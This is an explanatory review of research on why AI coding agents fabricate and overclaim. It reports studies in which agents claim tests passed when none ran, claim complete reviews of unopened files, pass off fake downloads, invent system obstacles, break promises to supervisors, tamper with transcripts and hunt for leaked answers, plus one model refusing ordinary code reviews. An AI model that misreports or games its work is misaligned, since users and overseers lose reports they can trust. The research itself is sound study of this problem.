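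Across 2,327 sessions the median difference was exactly zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the log. But they favoured the plan more as the work departed further from it (a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). Reports were usually closer to the log when the agent had followed its plan exactly, and closer to the plan when it had departed furthest. Part of this pattern may come from the calculation, because both measures use the same log, and a log with few types of action will tend to match both the plan and the report poorly. The relationship held after allowing for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but that does not entirely remove the problem. The comparison also covers only the order and type of actions, so it does not show that the reports were false.

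The study used a language model for two steps, and the researchers checked both by hand. Plan extraction passed, scoring 0.81, above the threshold of 0.75 they had set beforehand. The second step, judging whether the log supported each claim, failed. The model agreed with the human coder on only 56% of 99 claims (a kappa of 0.19), and it accepted 67% of them, while the human coder accepted 36%. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the model's result that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. That figure is close to Yang and colleagues' 37.24% only by coincidence, since theirs is a percentage of reports, not claims.

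The hand-checked claims are still useful as examples. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which its only commands searched the text of the test files. Another reported that it had created a pull request, but its log contained no command to create one.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring whether reports leave out things that matter in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026). They gave an agent 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent had to investigate the problem, fix it, test the fix and report, and then assess the remaining risk. After each of these four stages, a language model extracted facts from the full record of the run and wrote questions about them. Another instance of the model answered these questions twice, once from the agent's reports and the user's instructions,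 and once from the full record.

In one task on the web framework Django, the agent discovered that its work could crash the server on some customised systems. This could happen when a user changed their password and then visited the site from another device, where they should have been logged out. The agent did not convey this risk in its reports. The model with the full record described it correctly in all three attempts, and the model with only the reports failed every time.

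Over 4,799 questions, the model scored 92.7% from the full record, 73.6% from everything displayed in the terminal (the window where the agent's activity appears), and 52.0% from the reports. The difference remained when the work succeeded. After the final stage of 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed the fix, the model scored 91.9% from the full record and 57.1% from the reports.

Some of the missing facts were surely trivial, because the questions were drawn from the record and could be about details such as the name of a script. But the gap was 36 points on a sample of 125 questions that two models had rated as relevant to a supervisor's decisions. When Xu and colleagues repeated the whole measurement with a different model, the overall gap was 39.8 points instead of 40.7. The main weakness is that they did not choose the 37 tasks at random and included too few difficult ones. The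 agent was also explicitly told to report its tests and assess risks, which many developers never ask for.

The reports mentioned most of the lost facts, but in too little detail to answer the question. Two people examined a sample and estimated that such cases made up 55% and 59% of the loss. In one task, the agent mentioned a test with a fake database program but did not explain that it had written two test scripts with different purposes. Adding bare mentions to reports did not improve the answers, but adding evidence from the record improved them by 19 points. The researchers chose that evidence knowing the correct answers.

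Reports can also be improved without making them longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, scores on the questions in that experiment rose from 67% to 75%. The agents had the missing information too, and answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly. A developer could have learned of the Django risk by asking about it, but would have found no reason to ask in the reports.

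## Why a model guesses when it lacks the information a task needs

In the date import from the opening section, the agent needed to know whether the customer writes the day or the month first, but its instructions, files and tools had not supplied that fact. A missing fact that the task requires is an information gap. The three main explanations of confabulation are that agents pursue the appearance of success, work from partial information, or follow the framing of a request. All three usually start from an information gap, but they differ on why the agent fills it the way it does.

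An agent that lacks a fact it needs can search for it, ask somebody, say that it is missing, or guess. Searching is best when the fact is available, though agents don't always do it. Asking and admitting ignorance are both forms of abstention, because neither gives an answer. Abstention has a drawback, since an agent that gives up on a solvable problem is of little use. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) treats this as one of two opposite failures in coding agents. The other is carrying on after the evidence shows that something outside the agent's control is blocking the work.

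### Why text prediction produces false facts

The best-known account of why models guess is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

One explanation begins with pretraining. Suppose the training text contains no errors. Einstein's birthday appears in it many times, and the model learns the date. An ordinary person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or never. Nothing about a name reveals the date, so the model learns what a birthday looks like but not which date belongs to that person. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 possible dates, its guess will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

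Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with sorting. Take a set of statements, half of them valid and half of them random plausible errors. Label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and let m be the share of wrong labels. The model's own rate of false output is then at least

2m − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. For one person's birthday, V/E is tiny. If the model never saw the date, sorting is little better than tossing a coin, so m is close to one half and the error rate is close to 1.

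You can estimate how often a pretrained model will get facts wrong by counting the facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If you catch 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

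A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be useless at predicting text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, so the errors are a result of successful pretraining.

### When guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which scores a code change by whether it passes the tests.

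Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p)L.

Guessing beats abstaining when this is above zero, which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L).

A model with a 30% chance of being right should guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer (L = 0), because the threshold is zero and a guess scores 0.3 points on average. With L = 3, the threshold is 0.75 and a guess scores an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so the model should abstain. For this model, abstaining becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds about 0.43.

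Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that ordinary benchmarks state the confidence threshold in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a mistake loses 3 points. A model could then answer or abstain according to the stated penalty, rather than guessing as though a blank were the worst possible answer.

The same arithmetic applies to coding agents trained on tests scored 1 or 0. An agent that stops to say it doesn't know the date order scores 0, the same as one that guesses wrong. With two equally likely orders, a guess scores 0.5 on average. For a real user, a question that leads to the right answer but takes up time worth c points has a value of 1 − c. If L = 3, the same guess averages −1, so asking is the best choice as long as c is below 1. But in a benchmark where nobody replies, a question scores 0.

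### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues accept that an agent makes fewer errors when it can search for facts missing from its training, but right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess whenever the search finds nothing. They also argue that hallucination is not inevitable, since a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Their proof that errors must occur covers only models whose probabilities match the training text.

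The mathematics also relies on a narrow definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything the source of the training documents can produce, true or not. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was correct. The 2025 paper instead defines errors as plausible falsehoods, but it assumes the training text contains none. Real text contains many, which should lead to more errors.

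Kalai and colleagues define an error in a way that leaves out requests whose meaning depends on something outside the prompt, such as a question about phones from a user who meant landlines. They acknowledge this limit, which matters more for coding agents. The date import is one such request, so counting rare facts in the training text can't show how likely a model is to get it wrong. The scoring rule still applies, because it depends only on the chance that the grader will accept the answer.

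The rule describes what a good test-taker would do, but it doesn't show that tests cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which different scoring changed how often a model guessed.

### Internal features for known and unknown names

To abstain at the right moment, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the fact. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for one using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret. It found features that respond to names the model can recall facts about, such as known athletes, and others that respond to names it cannot. According to an early abstract of the paper, adjusting these features could make the model refuse questions about familiar names, or invent details about unfamiliar ones that it would otherwise have declined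 to discuss.

Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. As the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* summarises it, the model refuses by default, and features for known names suppress the refusal. Anthropic suggests that many hallucinations occur when these features suppress the refusal even though the model has no answer, and the model then produces a plausible one.

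The post also describes an experiment in Arabic on the small model Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Adjusting the features worked on that wrong answer too, so they seem to track whether a name is familiar rather than whether what the model learned about it is true.

This evidence applies better to questions about people and places than to software work. Every word in the request "The date import fails for our new customer" is familiar, so a signal that responds to unfamiliar names doesn't warn the agent that a fact is missing. The agent has to work that out from the task itself.

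### Whether coding agents notice gaps and ask

In the public coding sessions described earlier, agents rarely asked for clarification, but nobody knows how many turns called for a question. Experiments avoid this problem by removing known facts from a task.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a model to shorten the 500 problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, which removed details such as error messages and code samples. Another model had the full description and played the user. The six tested models almost never asked the user questions unless the prompt mentioned questions.

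The researchers then gave each model either a full or a shortened description and told it that it could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened descriptions. When the researchers added to the prompt that asking questions was critical to success, that share fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly about only 3% of the full ones. Encouragement didn't help every model. Llama 3.1 70B asked about more than 90% of both the full and the shortened descriptions, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

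When the researchers required the models to ask questions, every model solved more problems than it had from the shortened description alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full description. The models could use the answers, but most were poor at judging when they needed them. The simulated user was probably more helpful than a real one, so the 89% may be too high. Qwen 3 Coder also guessed some missing details correctly from what it had learned in training.

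These gaps were there from the start, but many real ones appear only after work begins. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks with gaps that appear this way, half of them software changes and half database queries. Each task contained three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory facts. One query, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a fact only when asked about it. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of gaps it resolved by asking.

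| Model | Queries solved with all facts | Queries solved when it had to ask | Query gaps resolved | Software tasks solved with all facts | Software tasks solved when it had to ask | Software gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
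| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The sharp drop in solved tasks is partly due to the study's design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could solve at most 5% of the time without asking, and a model fails a task if it leaves even one gap unresolved. In ordinary work, some guesses turn out right, so an unresolved gap doesn't always lead to failure. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure of judgement, and on software tasks even the best model left nearly two-thirds of them unresolved.

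A model that notices it lacks information doesn't always ask for it. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. In 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that the classifier labeled "alignment", the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models rarely recognized that they were stuck, and mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing.

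Under the scoring rule, an agent should guess less often when a mistake would do more damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 routine operations, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. They worded each request in 32 ways and ran five combinations of model and harness. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained, low-impact setting, and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live system. They behaved as if the rule's L had hardly changed. However, the test had only two levels of risk, and the models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

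Vague targets caused far more harm. In runs where the agent acted, it touched a wrong object 9.6% of the time when the request named the target exactly, and 75.1% of the time when the wording was vaguest (for instance, "the old one"). Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. When a target is missing, the agent has an obvious question to ask, since it can list the candidates and check which one the user means.

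How often an agent asks also depends on its harness. Ji and colleagues found that the model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5% in another, OpenCode. They suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking a more prominent option. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Across 48 tasks with unclear or missing information, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

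An agent sometimes has no way to tell that information is missing. When Huang and colleagues removed the goal of a task, the success rate fell from 76.5% to 12.5%. They estimate that full answers to the questions the agents asked would have raised it to 36.6%. When they removed a restriction, such as a ban on opening protected material, agents finished the work as often as before but broke the unstated rule in about 95% of runs. No run counted as a success, and answers to the agents' questions would have raised the success rate to only 3.2%. The agents often had no reason to suspect a rule, so it would be unfair to call this poor judgement, but the user still gets finished work that does something they would have forbidden.

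Training can make a model better at asking for missing information. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. On 30 new tasks of each type, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. These results supply some of the evidence missing from Kalai and colleagues' argument, because they show that different scoring changed how the model handled gaps. They don't show that scoring made other models reluctant to ask.

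### When the rules forbid an honest reply

An agent may also guess because its instructions don't let it decline to answer. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, J.P. Morgan, 2026) starts from an incident in a test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. A user threatened that the connection would "die" unless the agent handed over billing information. The agent replied with a fake software error, and did so twice more when the user persisted. When the user offered to verify their identity, the agent carried on as normal.

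The researchers then created such conflicts on purpose. They told a GPT-4o agent to help a customer with a bill but blocked it from viewing the bill, and had a second model play the increasingly frustrated customer. In stages, they added rules that barred honest ways out, such as admitting to being an AI or blaming company policy. At the four mildest levels, the agent fabricated nothing in 360 turns, but leaked data or dropped its role instead.

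At a stricter level, the agent had no billing data and had to stay in character. Its prompt said only that the customer's record was loading. The agent made up an "audit restriction" that it said was blocking the details, and later a "billing module" that it said was slow to complete a hand-off. Rodríguez and colleagues call this constraint-evasive fabrication, in which the agent invents an outside obstacle because every true reply would break a rule. It happened in six of eight 60-turn sessions, on between 1 and 30 turns in each.

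Rodríguez and colleagues also gave the agent the real balance and payment date partway through a conversation to test whether this would stop the fabrication. If the agent had not yet fabricated anything, it used the figures. After one fabricated turn, it acknowledged them but still claimed that the system had problems. In the four trials with two or more fabricated turns, it ignored them and kept inventing obstacles. The researchers conclude that fabrication reinforces itself and that a lack of knowledge cannot fully explain it.

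That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers ran each condition once, on one model, which is now old. At each level, the agent that received the data later had also fabricated more, so the length of the conversation could account for some of the difference. In two of the four failed trials, the rules forbade the agent from retracting earlier claims, so it was partly following the rules when it ignored the data. Some of the earlier rules had also permitted "plausible explanations" and hinted at this kind of excuse. The study shows that rules can push an agent into fabrication, but not how often this happens in normal use. A coding agent might face a similar conflict if it is told not to ask questions and to deliver a finished result, but the researchers tested only banking roles.

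### False statements about the agent's own record

Missing information cannot explain a false statement about something already in the transcript. For example, in one of the real sessions described earlier, the agent miscounted to-do items, and in another it claimed that all tests passed when it had run none.

Kalai and colleagues' theory covers part of this, because a model can also process the information it has badly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, although the word was in the question. Kalai and colleagues link this to tokens, because the model receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out step by step, counts correctly. A wrong count of to-do items may have a similar cause.

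Missing information is a weaker explanation when an agent reports a test run that never happened. Forgetting is also an unlikely cause in most cases, because agents in the experiment on omitted facts usually answered correctly when researchers asked about their runs. If an agent can state the truth when asked but still writes something false in its report, the cause is probably something other than missing information, such as what its training rewarded.

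## Whether agents fabricate because training rewards the appearance of success

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research offers an explanation based on training. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood in April 2026, he described running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult jobs. The models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He calls this apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the model behaves as though its aim were to look successful, possibly at the expense of other goals.

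In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. The model also added no way to interrupt the program and ran no tests. In its report, it described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, the model answered that it had not.

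Greenblatt thinks the main cause is the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. He suspects a jumble of habits that scored well, not a deliberate plan to deceive, and he calls the account speculative. It rests mostly on his own use of the models, which leans towards very hard jobs where he expects more of this behaviour. The explanation has four premises, which researchers can examine separately:

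1. Graders often judge the report and not the work behind it.
2. Claiming success costs less than achieving it.
3. Training strengthens whatever scores well, including false claims.
4. The habit carries over from training into real use.

### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents misreport their work on jobs that are long but possible. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios, in which an agent must audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the configuration of an infrastructure system (100), judge whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240), or turn a software team's backlog into a work plan (519 documents). Each job ends in a one-page brief. The prompts asked the agent to explain how it had scoped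 its review, and did not pressure it or give it a reason to lie.

The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their makers' own harnesses and four models with downloadable weights in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A program searched the transcripts for text from each file and counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent or a subagent. A language model then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of unopened files.

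In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Its review was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. The agent claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of them and did not mention the unopened files in 27.5%.

| Model | Runs | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
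| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
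| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |

The researchers also planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned their readers. The unread material explains most of the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the evidence for them, and 1.8% when they had not.

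The design counts against the innocent explanation that agents ran out of room in the context window. The smallest window among the eight proprietary models holds 500,000 tokens. The proofs, the largest collection, fill 76% of it, and each of the others fills at most 27%. The agent's own output and context rot may still have caused trouble in the proof review, but the security audit came to only about 17,000 tokens. Lack of room would also explain why an agent skipped a file, but not why it then claimed to have read it.

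Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six of the models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the rest. With subagents, the average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. Among the incomplete reviews, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not improve honesty.

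That conclusion is a little harsh. Misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 out of 600, so a user would have received fewer of them. Some of these false claims may also come from missing information, because a main agent sees only its subagents' final messages and may not know that one of them skipped a file.

The 67.9% is not a rate for everyday work. Smyth and colleagues built large, nested collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus. OverclaimBench also did not test the effect of training. It compares finished models and does not include two versions of any model that differ only in how developers graded them during training, so evidence that training causes overclaiming has to come from elsewhere.

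### What graders reward

For much coding work the first premise is false, because a grader that runs tests doesn't evaluate the report. When an attempt passes, training still reinforces its report along with its code, as the Xiaomi example in the opening section showed. This explains how false reports could survive training, but not why they would become more common than true ones, since an accurate report on the same code would be reinforced just as much.

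The premise that training rewards the appearance of success fits better where no test can check the work, as with a security review, a research summary or a plan. The grader is then usually a person or another model reading what the agent wrote. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, evaluators who give credit for stated success may reward the report rather than the work. A grader may also penalise disclosure by scoring an agent that admits to skipping 40 files below one that claims to have covered everything. Experiments with human graders, described in the section on reviewers, support part of this.

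The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's model o3. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce had people and AI systems question a pre-release version in more than a thousand conversations. The model often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, and justified these claims at length when challenged. It had no tool for running code, yet it claimed to have run code on a laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and to have copied the numbers into its answer. Transluce found 71 transcripts with this claim.

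Smyth and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, report that the company later attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI can inspect its own graders, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But it reached that explanation after the fact, and a stronger test would be to train the same model twice with different graders and compare the two versions' reports of their actions.

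Showing graders the full transcript would remove the most obvious weakness, but agents can falsify transcripts too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026, some expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tested ways of tampering with them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR that found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

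### The cost of doing the work

The second premise is plainly true of a long review, because opening 519 documents takes many tool calls and claiming to have opened them takes one sentence. Whether a false claim also scores better depends on how often the grader catches it. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a review that looks complete, 0.5 to one that admits a gap, and 0 to one with a false claim that it catches. If the grader catches one false claim in ten, a false claim averages 0.9 points. Admitting the gap scores better only if the grader catches more than half of false claims.

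Training must also discourage or limit effort, or the agent could simply do the work. Greenblatt suggests that it does so through penalties for long runs and harnesses that cut a run off when the context window is full. Opus 4.5 often declared a job finished just before it ran out of context. Its successor, Opus 4.6, has a window five times larger and usually stopped well before the limit, so the threat of running out cannot be the whole cause.

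If agents take shortcuts because honest work takes a lot of effort, they should take more of them on harder tasks. METR found that cheating was concentrated on its hardest tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found the same pattern for a different shortcut, searching for a leaked answer instead of solving the problem.

In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This result fits the account above less well, because an agent that weighed the chance of getting caught should have been more careful when it had skipped most of the material. The similar rates look more like a fixed habit of ending with a claim of completion, which is closer to Greenblatt's jumble of habits than to calculation.

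### What models learn from the score

The third premise is close to true by definition, since this kind of training works by making high-scoring output more likely. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines an extreme case in which a model writes an answer and also grades it. If the model's reward is the grade itself, a number from 0 to 1, then an honest grade for an imperfect answer earns less than 1, while a grade of 1 earns the maximum even if the answer is nonsense. The models in the experiments inflated their grades.

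Real graders are harder to fool, and it is less obvious what a model learns from them. It might pick up a narrow habit, such as ending every report with "all done", or it might learn more generally to work out what the grader rewards and supply it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the general version reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

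They changed those beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences are swapped. The documents describe only these preferences, not how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. In the same test, each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding job.

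Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to checkpoints of o3, which are copies saved at different points in training. The training run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
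| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report, gave the same pattern.

The researchers also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed in the other two, including the most realistic coding test.

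Training that directly rewarded cheating strengthened the effect. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

This is the best evidence that training on scores can make honesty depend on the grader, but it has limits. These checkpoints were never released, and their beliefs about the grader were artificial. Later checkpoints might also have learned the documents better, though Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other alternatives and found none that accounted for the results. The experiment also tested broken promises rather than false work reports, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that the mechanism produces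 overclaims.

### Whether the habit carries over

To test the fourth premise fully, researchers would have to follow a habit from a known training task into ordinary use. Gui instead tested finished models in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every one looked for it anyway. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then the files where the version-control system stores old data, and then the whole disk. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. Their persistence does look like a habit from somewhere else, but Gui inferred their training history and did not observe it.

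Smyth and colleagues cite more direct evidence from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models that learned to cheat in realistic coding training also began to behave badly in other ways. Standard safety training removed the problem in tests that resembled chat but not in tests where the model acted as an agent.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that agents readily give false reports after ordinary failures. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in environments where something was broken, and used GPT-5 to judge whether the final reply disclosed the problem. They define deception as reporting a failed run as a success, regardless of intent.

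| What was wrong | What counted as deception | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files was broken | Answering without disclosing the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file did not contain the information | Answering without disclosing the lack | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file would not open, but a similar one was nearby | Using the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
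| There was no download tool | Not disclosing the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | Not disclosing the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the last group, agents also wrote a fake version of the missing file and passed it off as the download in 45% of cases on average.

The instructions account for part of this. Many tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which made it hard to report a broken tool. In follow-up tests on three models, removing that demand reduced undisclosed failures by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything abnormal reduced deception from 63.8% to 25.0% for one DeepSeek model, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2, and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5. The deception that remained could reflect a habit from training, but the size of the drop shows that instructions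 can weaken any such habit considerably.

To address o3's false claims, OpenAI trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting that the tasks could not be done. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 always disclosed the failure when the file did not exist, but hid it in 72.5% of cases when the file existed and the agent had no way to download it. Guo and colleagues credit OpenAI's measures for GPT-5's honesty about missing files. If they are right, the model learned to be honest about one kind of impossible task, but little of that honesty transferred to a very similar one.

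OverclaimBench suggests the same thing. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that remedy, yet they claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%. This does not prove that the remedy failed, because nobody ran the benchmark on a GPT-5.6 without it. The remedy also dealt with impossible tasks, whereas the benchmark's tasks were possible, and an agent that has learned to admit it can't do a task may not have learned to admit it didn't finish one.

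### Other readings of the same evidence

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce overclaiming. One is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the measure of success without achieving the intended goal. Here the grader cannot distinguish a finished job from a convincing report of one, so false reports earn rewards during training.

The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns the wrong goal even though the grader makes no mistakes. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known example, a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. Both goals led to the same behaviour in training. Similarly, if training tasks are so short that agents always finish them, "finish the job" and "report that the job is finished" earn the same score. The difference appears only when a job is long enough that the agent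 might stop early.

These two explanations call for different fixes. If the cause is specification gaming, developers should make graders compare the report with the work. If it is goal misgeneralisation, better graders would change nothing on the old tasks, and developers would need new tasks on which agents often fall short. OpenAI combined both fixes by using impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure, so its mixed results don't support one explanation over the other.

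A third possibility is that models imitate the reports in their training text, which requires no reward for false claims. People usually write a report after they have done the work, so those reports mostly describe finished jobs, and a model that continues such text will tend to report that the work is done. In one follow-up test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model certified the proof and described what one would expect it to contain instead of what was in the file. It restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none.

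The oldest model in Guo and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, dates from before developers relied heavily on test-scored training for coding agents. It still failed to disclose 97.5% of failed downloads when it lacked the tool. This is hard to attribute to coding rewards, but it could come from imitation or from earlier post-training that favoured answers people liked. Guo and colleagues lean towards the post-training explanation. They suggest that models learn to sound helpful and complete, and that agents treat a tool error as a minor glitch because it is only a line of text. In their view, neither requires an aim to deceive.

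Imitation alone does not easily explain the o3 results, because the dependence on the grader grew during training, long after the model had learned how reports usually read. Imitation and reward can also both contribute, with imitation producing the first false reports and training reinforcing them. Running OverclaimBench on checkpoints from one training run would help to distinguish the explanations. Overclaims should appear from the start if imitation causes them, and should become more common as training goes on if either reward-based explanation is right.

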